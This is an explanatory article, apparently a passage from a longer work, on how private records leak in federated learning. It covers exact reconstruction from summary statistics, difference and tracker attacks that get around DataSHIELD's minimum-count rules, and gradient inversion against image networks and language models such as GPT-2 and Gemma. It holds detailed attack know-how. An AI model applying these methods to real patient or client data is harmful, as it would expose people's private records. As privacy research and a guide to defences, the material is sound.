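The hospital could instead pick one patient at random, send that patient's result with a name attached, and discard the other 999. This would give a terrible estimate of the infection rate, because it throws away 99.9% of the information, and it would completely expose that patient. The circle example loses only the length of an average, which was hardly private. Statistical efficiency therefore doesn't show whether privacy is protected. This is also why the bounds on accuracy under formal privacy guarantees, known as minimax rates, need a separate theory.

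A summary reveals less about a person the more datasets could have produced it and the more those datasets disagree about that person. With few records or many parameters, there may be only one such dataset.

### Small sites and models that fit too well

In the extreme case, a site has only one record, and its average is that record. If the site fits a bell curve with a known mean of zero, the estimated variance is the square of the record's value, which reveals the value except for its sign.

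Summaries of three records can reveal almost as much. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) studies regressions in which each site has its own baseline. Each site sends summaries, including $X^\top X$, that let a central analyst rebuild the likelihood for the pooled data exactly, so sending them instead of raw data loses no accuracy. The paper gives the example of a clinic with three patients and three yes-or-no columns: tested positive for COVID-19, male, and tested at a drive-through. The $X^\top X$ that the clinic sends is a three-by-three matrix with ones in the first two places on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

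The diagonal shows that one patient tested positive, one was male and nobody used the drive-through. The zero in the first row, second column shows that no patient was both positive and male. So the clinic saw a woman who tested positive, a man who tested negative and a woman who tested negative. Only the order of the rows is missing, and anyone who knows that a particular man went there that day can tell that he tested negative.

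The attack works because every entry must be 0 or 1. A table of real numbers could not be recovered this way, because infinitely many tables $X$ give the same $X^\top X$. Even with 0s and 1s, adding a fourth patient can make the table ambiguous. One patient with all three traits and three patients with a different single trait each produce the same matrix as three patients with a different pair of traits each and one with none. Such ambiguity gives patients at small sites little protection in general. Hanada and colleagues simulated sites with 2 to 20 patients and 3, 5 or 10 yes-or-no columns, and used an integer-programming solver to look for a table that matched each matrix. Without added noise, the solver often recovered the true table, particularly at the smallest sites.

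Adding parameters to a model has much the same effect as removing patients from its data. When a linear regression has as many coefficients as records, it normally passes through every data point. Suppose a clinic fits a line for blood pressure against age to two patients, aged 40 and 60, and reports an intercept of 90 and a slope of 0.8. Anyone who knows the two ages can work out that the blood pressures were 122 and 138. The coefficients alone would not be enough, but ages are often easy to find out. Schalk and colleagues warn that private data can be reverse-engineered when the number of coefficients equals the number of records.

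One badly chosen column can reveal a patient's exact outcome, however large the dataset. If a regression includes a yes-or-no column for a rare disease that only one patient has, the fit sets that column's coefficient so that the prediction for this patient is exactly right. In a regression of blood pressure on this column alone, the intercept plus the coefficient equals the patient's blood pressure, even if the other 9,999 patients' readings stay hidden.

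### Models that contain records

Some fitted models contain actual data. The median of 21 salaries is one employee's exact salary, though it doesn't identify the employee. The median is also the maximum likelihood estimate of the centre of a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked alternative to the bell curve, so an ordinary fitting procedure can disclose someone's exact value. For data that do follow a bell curve, the median is only about 64% as efficient as the mean in large samples, so a site that sent the median would lose about a third of the information and still disclose one record's exact value. The median is, however, harder to attack by subtraction. A newcomer who earns far more than everyone else moves it no further than one who earns slightly more than the middle, so the change may reveal little beyond which half the newcomer belongs to.

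A nearest-neighbour classifier goes all the way. It predicts a new patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so the "model" is the training data plus a rule for measuring similarity. A hospital that sends this model has sent its records. Support vector machines are a partial case. They separate two classes with a boundary that depends only on some of the training records, the support vectors, and in the common version with a nonlinear kernel the model computes

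$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

where $k$ measures similarity. To evaluate this for a new $x$, the receiver needs the support vectors $x_i$ themselves, and so the model file contains those patients' measurements. In a linear support vector machine, the sum collapses into a single vector of weights, and the site can send that instead. Whether "sending the model" means sending records can therefore depend on a choice that a data scientist made purely for accuracy.

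The opposite idea is to use invented records. Han and Liu (2016), in *Bootstrap Model Aggregation for Distributed Statistical Learning*, start from the problem that a server often cannot average parameters at all, for instance because two sites have fitted models with different numbers of components. In their approach, the server draws $s$ synthetic records from each of the $d$ local models, puts them all together and fits one model to the result. This approximates KL averaging, but the random draws add error. With $n$ real records in total, the squared error is of order

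$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{ds}$$

so the server needs about as many synthetic records as there were real ones. Han and Liu reduce the second term to $1/(ds^2)$. They refit each local model to its own synthetic sample and, since the server knows the parameters that generated the sample, use the discrepancy to correct for the luck of the draw. In one version, each synthetic record gets a weight equal to its probability under the original local model divided by its probability under the refitted one. For 100 sites with 10,000 records each, this cuts the synthetic records needed per site from around 10,000 to around 100, ignoring constants.

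None of this affects privacy, because the server already has the local models and generates the synthetic records from them. A hospital could keep its model and send only synthetic records, but anyone who receives enough of them can closely reconstruct the model, so the records are about as safe as the model itself. If the model is a bell curve fitted to 1,000 blood pressures, the records reveal very little. If it is a mixture of many bell curves and one of them fits tightly around a single unusual patient, some synthetic records will nearly copy that patient's data.

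### Minimum counts and how to get round them

Research platforms usually refuse to report on small groups. DataSHIELD, an open-source project begun in 2009 and used by many health studies, lets an analyst send commands to the computers that hold each study's data and returns only summaries. Schalk and colleagues explain the basic rule with an example in which a sum, mean or variance may leave the site only if it covers at least five observations.

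*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. By default, the software withholds a table if any non-empty cell represents fewer than three people, and it won't create a subset with fewer than three rows. It refuses to fit a regression with more than 0.33 coefficients per record, so a model fitted to 30 patients can have at most nine coefficients. It never returns residuals or fitted values, which would give one number per patient. Each study can change the thresholds. Many data custodians set the minimum count to five or ten, while a study of a rare disease may have to set it to one, which removes the limit.

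These rules block several of the disclosures above, such as the average of one salary and the line through two patients. A minimum of three would let Hanada and colleagues' clinic describe its three patients, but the cap on coefficients would stop it from fitting a regression with three predictors. Avraam and colleagues also say that DataSHIELD's synthetic data "cannot be used to disclose any original individual-level information". That claim is too strong, because the risk of disclosure depends on the model that generates the data.

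The larger weakness is that a minimum count applies to each summary separately. The two salary averages covered 20 and 21 people, so both would pass a threshold of 3, 5 or 10. An analyst can also compare overlapping groups in the same dataset, without waiting for someone to join. Suppose a dataset includes 12 women over 80, and the analyst knows that one of them, a neighbour, is the only smoker. The analyst asks how many of the 12 women have dementia and how many of the 11 non-smokers do, and the answers are four and three. The neighbour must therefore have dementia, even though no cell in either table is below three.

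Computer scientists knew about this long before federated learning. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* points out that a minimum group size needs a matching maximum, because otherwise a user can ask about everybody and then about everybody but one. Even both limits together do not help much. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz show that a user can almost always work out the answer for a forbidden small group by combining answers about permitted larger ones. They call the descriptions of those larger groups trackers, such as "women over 80 who don't smoke" in the example.

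DataSHIELD's developers know about the problem and call it a subsetting or difference attack. An administrator can choose a mode that blocks the functions for cutting data into subsets, but the default mode allows them. This is understandable, since much of epidemiology requires analyzing groups such as women and men separately. The default mode blocks other functions, such as those that generate columns of random numbers. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) explain the danger of such functions in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*. If an analyst can place a column of known numbers next to a private column and get their covariance, the result is one linear equation in the private values. With enough different known columns and the private column's mean, the analyst can solve for every private value, even though each covariance is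 computed over the entire dataset.

The remaining protection is mostly deterrence. DataSHIELD logs every command, so a study can investigate afterwards and bar the person responsible. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* states that protection rests mainly on such organizational safeguards and controlled release, without formal worst-case guarantees, and reports no known malicious attack of this multi-step kind. Relying on deterrence is reasonable for accredited researchers who have signed agreements and could lose their careers. It works less well for the operator of a federated learning server, who receives a new summary every round without making unusual requests and can subtract one from another without it appearing in any hospital's log. Hospitals can at least follow Avraam and colleagues' advice to analyse a fixed snapshot of the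 data instead of a live database, so that consecutive summaries don't differ by one newly admitted patient.

The other defense against subtraction is to give inexact answers. Rounding the two salary averages left a range of 41,000 for the newcomer's pay, and carefully chosen random noise can hide it better. However, Dwork and Yekhanin describe results showing that any mechanism that distorts its answers too little is insecure. *Federated privacy-protected meta- and mega-omics data analysis in multi-center studies* describes a DataSHIELD extension for genetic data that combines minimum counts with added noise.

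## Why a gradient can contain the records it was computed from

A single gradient from a neural network can be enough for an attacker to recover the records it was computed from, because it contains hundreds of differently weighted sums of those records. An attacker who subtracts one average from another needs two summaries.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the numbers in a record $x$ by its own weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias. It then applies a simple function to the result, $z = w \cdot x + b$, and passes the output to the next layer. If the first layer is fully connected, each of its neurons receives the entire record.

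The weights and the bias affect the loss $L$ only through $z$. Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss rises as $z$ rises. Raising the bias slightly raises $z$ by the same amount, so the gradient's entry for the bias is $c$. Raising the weight on the $j$th number raises $z$ by $x_j$ times as much, so the entry for that weight is $c\,x_j$. For all the weights together,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

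Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, as long as $c$ is not zero. Suppose the record is $(3, 5)$ and $c = 0.2$. The client sends gradients of $0.6$ and $1.0$ for the two weights and $0.2$ for the bias. The server divides the weight gradients by $0.2$ and gets 3 and 5, without knowing anything about the rest of the network. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, credit Phong and colleagues with first showing that gradients leak training data in this way.

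Logistic regression is a single neuron with $c = p - y$. A hospital that computed a FedSGD gradient on one patient would therefore send all 22 measurements multiplied by $c$, along with $c$ itself. The sign of $c$ also reveals the outcome, since $p - y$ is negative if the patient died and positive if the patient survived.

### Separating the records in a batch

Now suppose the client adds a second record, $(1, 1)$, for which $c = 0.1$. The contributions add up, so the weight entries become $0.7$ and $1.1$ and the bias entry becomes $0.3$. The ratio is now $(2.33, 3.67)$, which is neither record. If the client averages over the batch instead of summing, every entry halves and the ratio stays the same. In general, the ratio is

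$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\, x_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

which is a weighted average of the records. Here the first record has a weight of two thirds and the second a weight of one third. The weights always add up to one, but some can be negative, because raising $z$ may increase the loss on one record and reduce it on another. If a second neuron has $c = 0.2$ for the first record and $c = -0.1$ for the second, its ratio is $(5, 9)$, which lies outside the range of both.

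A logistic regression gives the server only one average of the batch's records, which hides individual patients reasonably well if the batch is large. A network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer gives 1,000 different averages of the same batch, and some of them may include only one record.

This happens because most networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to $z$. ReLU passes $z$ on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. When $z$ is negative, a small change in the weights doesn't change the output, so $c$ is zero and the record doesn't contribute to that neuron's average. If $z$ is positive for only one record in the batch, the neuron's ratio is exactly that record. Boenisch and colleagues found that even gradients from large batches contain individual records in this form, though the share an observer can recover falls as batches grow.

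If each neuron responded to each record at random with probability one half, a neuron would respond to exactly one record in a batch of 100 about once in $10^{28}$ tries. Real neurons differ much more in how many records they respond to. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) explains that a neuron whose weights line up with the average image responds to nearly every image. Neurons whose weights point the other way respond only to unusual images, so they are the ones that single out records.

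Recovering one record makes it easier to recover the next. Suppose a third neuron responds only to $(1, 1)$, so the server has that record exactly. The server also has the model, so it can run the record through it and compute the record's contribution to every other neuron's gradient. This requires the record's label, but the server can try every possible label and keep the one that reproduces the third neuron's bias entry. For the first neuron, the record contributes $(0.1, 0.1)$ to the weight entries and $0.1$ to the bias entry. Subtracting these from the observed $(0.7, 1.1)$ and $0.3$ leaves $(0.6, 1.0)$ and $0.2$, and the ratio is $(3, 5)$ again.

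The server can also use the label test to tell which ratios are real records, because a mixture of several records almost never reproduces the observed bias entry, whatever label the server tries. This matters because the EDPB's test for anonymity depends partly on whether an attacker can tell which guesses are right.

### How much a passive observer recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi published this method of repeated subtraction in September 2026. An observer who changed nothing recovered 94 to 100% of the records in batches of up to 128 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The recovered records were exact and came with their labels.

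The experiments used conditions that favored recovery. Each client sent one FedSGD gradient, computed on a single batch. The network had a fully connected first layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and its weights were random, as they are at the start of training. The paper leaves FedAvg and networks with convolutional first layers, which are common for images, to future work. Results varied a lot between datasets. The table gives the percentage of records that the passive observer recovered.

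| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| Phone motion-sensor records (HARUS) | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Recovery drops so steeply because the process continues only if each subtraction exposes a new record. In one batch of 256, successive rounds removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records. The process then stopped, with 195 records left, because no neuron responded to just one of them. The first records removed were the unusual ones, which in the image tests tended to be darker pictures. If the same holds for hospital data, the records of patients with the rarest measurements are the easiest to recover.

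### Why an earlier limit does not apply

The result was surprising partly because *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) had proved a limit on attacks that isolate single records. A neuron responds to the records on one side of a boundary, which is a straight line if each record has two measurements and a flat surface if it has more. To isolate a record, the boundary must separate it from all the others, which is possible only for records at the corners of the batch's convex hull. With two measurements, the hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points.

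If three patients are aged 30, 50 and 70, a neuron that uses only age can respond to everyone above some age or everyone below it. It can therefore isolate the patient aged 30 or the one aged 70, but not the one aged 50.

Large batches have few corners relative to their number of records. If records have two measurements and are spread evenly over a disc, the expected number of corners grows no faster than the cube root of the number of records, so a batch eight times as large has about twice as many. For any fixed number of measurements, the fraction of records such an attack can recover tends to zero as the batch grows, in all three kinds of random data that Diana and colleagues analysed. The limit is tightest when records have few measurements, which seemed to make tables of clinical or financial data safer than images.

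The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the server must isolate each record from the whole batch. The server can avoid this restriction by subtracting records it has already recovered. Once it has recovered the patient aged 70, it can subtract that patient's contribution from the gradient of a neuron that responds to everyone over 40, which leaves only the patient aged 50. Each time the server removes the outer records, some of the inner ones become corners of the remaining batch.

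Another method recovers records exactly without isolating them. The first layer's weight gradient is the product of two tables, one holding each record's $c$ at each neuron and the other holding the records. Many pairs of tables have the same product, but ReLU sets about half of the $c$ values to zero, so the server can look for the pair whose first table has the most zeros. An early version, SPEAR, took exponentially longer as batches grew and became impractical at about 25 records. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses a faster search. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every test batch of 65 small photographs and 41% of the batches of 100, but no batch of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered all the batches of 150, because a wider layer gives the server more averages of the same records and so more equations to solve for them.

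These methods all work on a model that the server sends out unaltered. By altering the model, Boenisch and colleagues recovered more than half of the images in ImageNet batches of 100, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered over 90% of the records in batches of several hundred on many datasets. Clients that inspect the models they receive may notice some of these changes, but Boenisch and colleagues designed theirs to be hard to notice.

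### Searching for inputs with the same gradient

Division needs a suitable layer, but an attacker can also work by trial and error. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced this approach, now known as gradient matching. The attacker starts with a made-up record $x'$ and label $y'$, usually random noise, and computes the gradient they would produce on the shared model. It then adjusts them repeatedly to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent:

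$$\min_{x',\, y'} \big\| \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \big\|^2$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient. This is like ordinary training turned around: the model stays fixed and the data change. The method works with many kinds of network, including convolutional ones, because the attacker only needs to be able to compute gradients and how they change with the input.

Zhu and colleagues recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces from gradients. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03. They used a network with random weights and replaced its ReLU units with smoother ones, because the search needs second derivatives. For batches of several images, the plain method converged too slowly, and they attributed this to the many possible orders of the images. Adjusting one image at a time solved the problem, though larger batches still took more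 steps and left more stray pixels.

A year later, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the approach to high-resolution images and to deep networks that had already been trained. They compared the directions of the two gradients but not their lengths. They also added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, since real photographs are mostly smooth.

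Such a penalty helps because the gradient alone often doesn't determine the image. Boenisch and colleagues point out that different batches can produce nearly identical gradients. The search can also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the match worse, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Different random starts therefore lead to different images. Assumptions about what photographs look like help the search choose between candidates, but they may also add plausible details that weren't in the original. The result is usually an approximation, whereas division gives the exact record.

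It is much harder to tell whether an attack has worked when it reconstructs a table of numbers than when it reconstructs a photograph. Even an approximate photograph can show whose face it is. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person can see when a reconstructed image is garbled, but a wrong row of census data looks as believable as a right one. The paper describes an earlier attempt by Vero and colleagues to solve this problem, which ran the search 10 to 30 times and trusted the values on which the runs agreed most. This takes much longer and does not fully solve the problem.

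The two approaches can also work together. The ratios from the first two neurons above, $(2.33, 3.67)$ and $(5, 9)$, both lie on the line through the two records. A server that knows only the ratios can draw this line and search only along it. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) applies the same idea to images. For a batch of eight colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this reduces the search from 24,576 unknown pixel values to 56 coefficients. Restricting the search substantially improved the reconstructed images in some of the experiments, but not all.

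### Why text leaks differently

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and first looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If the model learns these vectors during training, the gradient has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and the rows for tokens that didn't occur in the batch are zero. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) points out that this directly reveals which words the client's text contains. McMahan and colleagues described the same leak for their bag-of-words model. The leak doesn't reveal word order, so "the doctor sued the patient" and "the patient sued the doctor" look the same.

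Gradient matching can in principle recover the order too, and Zhu and colleagues used it to reconstruct three sentences from a conference website almost perfectly. But *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) explains that searching is much harder for text than for images, because a picture with slightly wrong pixels is still recognizable, while a vector halfway between two tokens doesn't correspond to any word.

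The limited number of tokens also helps the attacker, who can simply test each one. *DAGER* (2024) does this using the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Each attention layer multiplies its input vectors by several matrices of weights. Let $Z$ be the table of input vectors, with one row for each of the $b$ tokens in the batch and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. If $Q = ZW$ is the result of one of these multiplications, the gradient for $W$ is

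$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors, for the same reason that a first-layer neuron's weight gradient is a weighted sum of records. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, these sums fill only a small part of the space. With two tokens in three dimensions, for example, they all lie in one plane. The vectors of the two real tokens normally lie in that plane too, while an unrelated token's vector almost certainly does not. The attacker can go through the vocabulary and keep the tokens whose vectors lie in the part of the space that the sums fill. This works even if the client withholds the gradient for the embeddings.

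A similar test on the second attention layer recovers the order of the tokens. In models such as GPT-2, which read from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time and discard every extension that fails the test. In a batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens in total, the first layer's test reduced GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second layer's test identified the 32 correct ones.

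*DAGER* recovered batches of eight film reviews almost perfectly from GPT-2's gradients. LAMP, a search method that uses a language model to favor natural sentences, scored 6.8 out of 100 for matching words on the same task. Models such as BERT, in which every token's vector depends on the whole text, are more resistant because the attacker has to test entire sentences. *DAGER* scored 37 on BERT with batches of eight reviews.

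The test stops working when the number of tokens in the batch reaches the hidden dimension, because the weighted sums can then fill the whole space and every token in the vocabulary passes. With GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the score for matching words fell from 98 with 32 film reviews to 3 with 64. With LLaMa-2, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, almost all the text could still be recovered with 128 reviews. A larger model can therefore make clients' text easier to recover.

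Clients that train only a small add-on to a large model may reveal less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to do this, replaces the full update to a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. Their width, called the rank, limits how many directions the gradient can contain. *DAGER* still recovered about 95% of the words at a rank of 256, but *MineGrad* (2026) found that *DAGER*'s performance drops sharply once the rank is smaller than the number of tokens in the text.

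Testing tokens one by one also requires precise gradients, since a small error can push a correct token's vector out of the plane. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TIGER* on Gemma 3, a more recent model from Google. When they stored the gradients as 16-bit numbers, as many systems do to save space, *DAGER* recovered nothing. *TIGER* searches for vectors that lie as close as possible to the right part of the space in each of the first 15 layers, then picks the nearest tokens. It scored 94.5 out of 100 on the same gradients. Because it relies on the same low-dimensional structure, it too loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension.

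## How far reconstruction succeeds on realistic updates

The attacks in the previous section mostly start from a single gradient, computed on one batch with a model the server knows exactly. Real clients often train for longer before they send an update. Researchers disagree about whether reconstruction still works in that case, and two papers at the same security conference in August 2025 reached opposite conclusions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reconstructed clients' images under conditions they chose to match real deployments. Two months later, *SPEAR++* still described it as "poorly understood when such attacks pose a realistic threat".

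The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) separates worst-case tests, which show what information an update can contain, from tests under production conditions, which show what a particular server would probably recover from it.

### Why several local steps make inversion harder

Suppose a FedAvg client takes $T$ steps from the shared model $w_0$ and ends at $w_T$. If $F_t$ is the average loss on the batch the client uses at step $t$, then with plain gradient descent

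$$w_0 - w_T = \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla F_t(w_t)$$

The server has $w_0$ and $w_T$ but not the models in between, and every gradient after the first depends on one of those models. An attacker can treat the sum of the gradients as a single gradient at $w_0$, but *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the mismatch grows with the number of steps.

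Dividing weight entries by bias entries still works in the simplest case, where a client trains twice on a single record. Suppose the record is $(3, 5)$, with $c = 0.2$ at the first step and $c = 0.1$ at the second. Leaving out the learning rate, which cancels, the weight entries add up to $0.9$ and $1.5$ and the bias entry to $0.3$, so dividing still gives $(3, 5)$.

With many records, each neuron's ratio is still a weighted average of the records, but they are harder to separate. A neuron that responded to only one record under $w_0$ may respond to others once its weights have changed. To subtract a record it has already recovered, the server needs that record's $c$ at every step, which it can't compute without the models it never saw.

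The server can instead simulate the client's training on made-up records and adjust them until the simulation ends at $w_T$. According to Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, the server must know the number of records, the batch size, the learning rate and any other training settings to do this, and the method relies heavily on knowing the labels.

### The case that the risk is limited

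Du and colleagues tested two search attacks on sets of four and eight small photographs. They measured success by LPIPS, which compares images using features from a trained neural network and is zero for identical images. They treated reconstructions scoring above 0.1 as unrecognizable. When the client took one training step on all the photographs together, one attack scored 0.019 for the set of four and 0.005 for the set of eight. After eight steps, its scores were 0.25 and 0.23. Both attacks scored above 0.1 on both sets by the fourth step.

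In that test the client used the same photographs at every step, and the attacker treated the update as one gradient. Du and colleagues also tried splitting the data into as many as ten batches. With ten batches, the scores were between 0.11 and 0.15, and knowing the batch size and being able to imitate the client's steps made almost no difference to the attacker's results.

They then varied the other conditions:

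- **Batch size and resolution.** With a single gradient from ResNet-18, a common image network, the attacks worked well only for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30.
- **Stage of training.** Recovery was best in the early rounds. For one network, VGG-11, the reconstructions had become useless after about 15 of 100 rounds.
- **Architecture.** Cutting a single skip connection, a shortcut that carries a layer's input past it, could be enough to make an attack fail.
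- **Processing the gradient.** Rounding each entry to 2 bits stopped the attacks on ResNet-18 and cost at most 5% in accuracy. Clipping, which limits how large the entries can get, had almost no effect on them.

Even fairly good reconstructions often missed the private details. The attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a picture but not its numbers or text.

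Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that the code for several attacks drew the network's initial weights from a much wider range than standard software uses, which makes images easier to recover from the gradients. With standard initial weights, the recovered images were very noisy, and with a trained network they were hardly recognizable. From a batch of 16 images, the better of two attacks recovered one.

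Wang and colleagues also found a mistake in the published code for two well-known attacks. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using the mean and spread of the current batch. The code put the client's network in evaluation mode, where these layers use stored averages instead. In an untrained network, the stored averages leave the data unchanged. Clients train in training mode, and when the researchers corrected the code, the attack they tested recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets.

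More local training may not always protect the data. In one of their experiments, a client passed repeatedly over the same few images, and the updates of an already trained network seemed to reveal more with each pass. Their attacker simulated the client's steps, which may explain why the result differs from Du and colleagues' first test. Extra steps on the same records give such an attacker no new records to separate.

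### The case that the risk is substantial

Fan and colleagues argue that the gradient held the information earlier attacks needed, and that those attacks failed because they searched badly. In one test, an older attack on single images stopped at an image whose gradient was about 0.15 to 0.2 from the true one. Adding visible noise to the real image changed its gradient by less than 0.1. The attack had therefore failed to find any image, right or wrong, whose gradient matched.

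Their own attack matches only the largest half of the gradient entries and damps steps that would overshoot. Du and colleagues had found something similar on GoogLeNet, where matching one block with 2.27% of the parameters gave an LPIPS of 0.088, while matching the full gradient gave 0.205 (lower means closer to the original image). If an attack works better when it ignores most of the gradient, it probably isn't yet close to recovering all the information the gradient contains.

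To choose realistic conditions, Fan and colleagues reviewed published studies and industrial software. They found that batches usually had 16 to 64 records, and that clients most often took either one step or one pass over their data. Wang and colleagues say that production systems routinely make several passes, so the two groups disagree about typical training conditions as well as about what leaks.

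Fan and colleagues' server is honest-but-curious and knows the learning rate and batch size. They report PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A PSNR of 20 means a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, and a PSNR of 10 means an error of about 0.32. On 64 skin-lesion photographs at once, the attack reached 22.2 from one gradient of a pretrained ResNet10. Du and colleagues had proved that exact recovery cannot be guaranteed when a batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters. This batch had about 9.6 million pixel values and the network roughly 5 million parameters, but photographs are smooth enough that an approximate copy needs far fewer numbers.

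The hardest dataset was microscope images of lung and colon tissue. Each of 100 clients held 200 images, so one pass in batches of 16 took about 12 steps.

| Local steps | Images used | PSNR, Fan and colleagues | PSNR, best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 64 | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 128 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| 12 | 192 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

At 12 steps, three volunteers compared the reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4%, or about 40 images per update, strongly overlapped in content. The figure for the best earlier attack was 0.35%. The new attack took about 20 minutes in total on one consumer graphics card.

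Local steps clearly helped the clients here but did not stop the attack. The learning rate was only 0.0001, which probably helped the attacker, because small steps keep the hidden models close to $w_0$. Protecting the clients by processing the gradients reduced accuracy more than in Du and colleagues' tests. At 12 steps, lowering the PSNR to 10 cut the model's accuracy from around 85% to around 50%. The two groups used different data, and Fan and colleagues tested rounding to 1 and 4 bits but not to 2.

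For text, Kalikman and colleagues showed in June 2026 that adding a little noise does not prevent reconstruction either. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every gradient entry of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, which barely affected training. From the gradient of a single 16-token text, *TIGER* still scored 71 out of 100 for matching words, down from 99 without noise. With eight texts, the score fell from 92 to 19. *DAGER* scored zero at every noise level. *TIGER* also scored 60 on a batch of 16 short texts from EmbeddingGemma, a model that reads the whole text at once, as BERT does. All these tests used the gradient of one batch, so they don't show how well the attacks work on updates from several local steps.

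More training steps do not weaken every attack. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026) tested low-rank updates to image transformers from clients with 16 images each. One attack that used an image generator kept improving as the number of steps increased to eight.

A server that alters the model can recover much more. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed a small convolutional network's weights but not its architecture. It recovered images from batches of 256 ImageNet photographs with an average PSNR of 41.6 dB, an error of less than 1% per pixel. Fan and colleagues' attack, which does not alter the model, recovered nothing meaningful at that batch size. *ARES* also tested FedAvg, but only with batches of eight. *No More Guessing* (Diana and colleagues) tested FedAvg on a client with 1,024 census records. It altered the model and, over 30 rounds of attack, recovered at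 least 25% of the records perfectly, and more than half in most settings. The share fell with more local training.

### What counts as success

An average PSNR is a poor guide to what someone could learn from a reconstructed image. If an image's pixels typically differ from their mean by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a plain grey rectangle of the right brightness scores about 12 dB. Wang and colleagues found cases where pure noise scored higher than a reconstruction with recognizable objects.

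Averages also hide the person who is worst affected. Suppose an attack on 16 patients returns 15 grey rectangles, each scoring 12, and one nearly perfect image scoring 40. The average is 13.75, close to Fan and colleagues' result after 12 steps, but 16 useless blurs could produce the same average.

Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Du and colleagues count an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognizable, but Fan and colleagues' reconstructions averaged 0.34 in the test where volunteers recognized a fifth of them. The volunteers' judgement is also imperfect because slides of the same tissue look alike, so a match in content may not identify one patient.

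For tables of records, the share of records recovered exactly is more informative, especially if the attacker can tell which ones are right. For text, scores based on matching words can be misleading. They count "the" as much as a surname, and they can be high even when a reconstruction reverses a diagnosis by getting only the word "negative" wrong.

An attack that completely fails to reconstruct the images can still do harm. Du and colleagues note that attackers can often infer the labels directly from the gradient. If a hospital is training a model to recognize a disease, the labels are its patients' diagnoses. Wang and colleagues expect labels to be harder to infer when many of a client's records share the same one.

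The right measure therefore depends on what is being assessed. Average similarity is useful for comparing two attacks on the same data. But under the European regulators' test of anonymity, whether an attacker can confidently single out even one patient matters more than average similarity.

### How quickly the limits have moved

Du and colleagues wrote that an honest-but-curious server could use exact methods only on a single image and a shallow network. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack of September 2026 went far beyond a single image. Wang and colleagues thought reconstruction from batches much larger than 16 would be nearly impossible, and a year later Fan and colleagues attacked batches of 64. The sceptical papers' experiments may all be sound, but they measured only the attacks that existed at the time. If a defense works only because nobody has found a better search method,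 it can fail once someone finds one, even if the system it protects hasn't changed.

The table gathers the main results. A "passive" server is honest-but-curious, and an "altering" one changes the model it sends out.

| Source | Server | Local steps | Batch | Data | Model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
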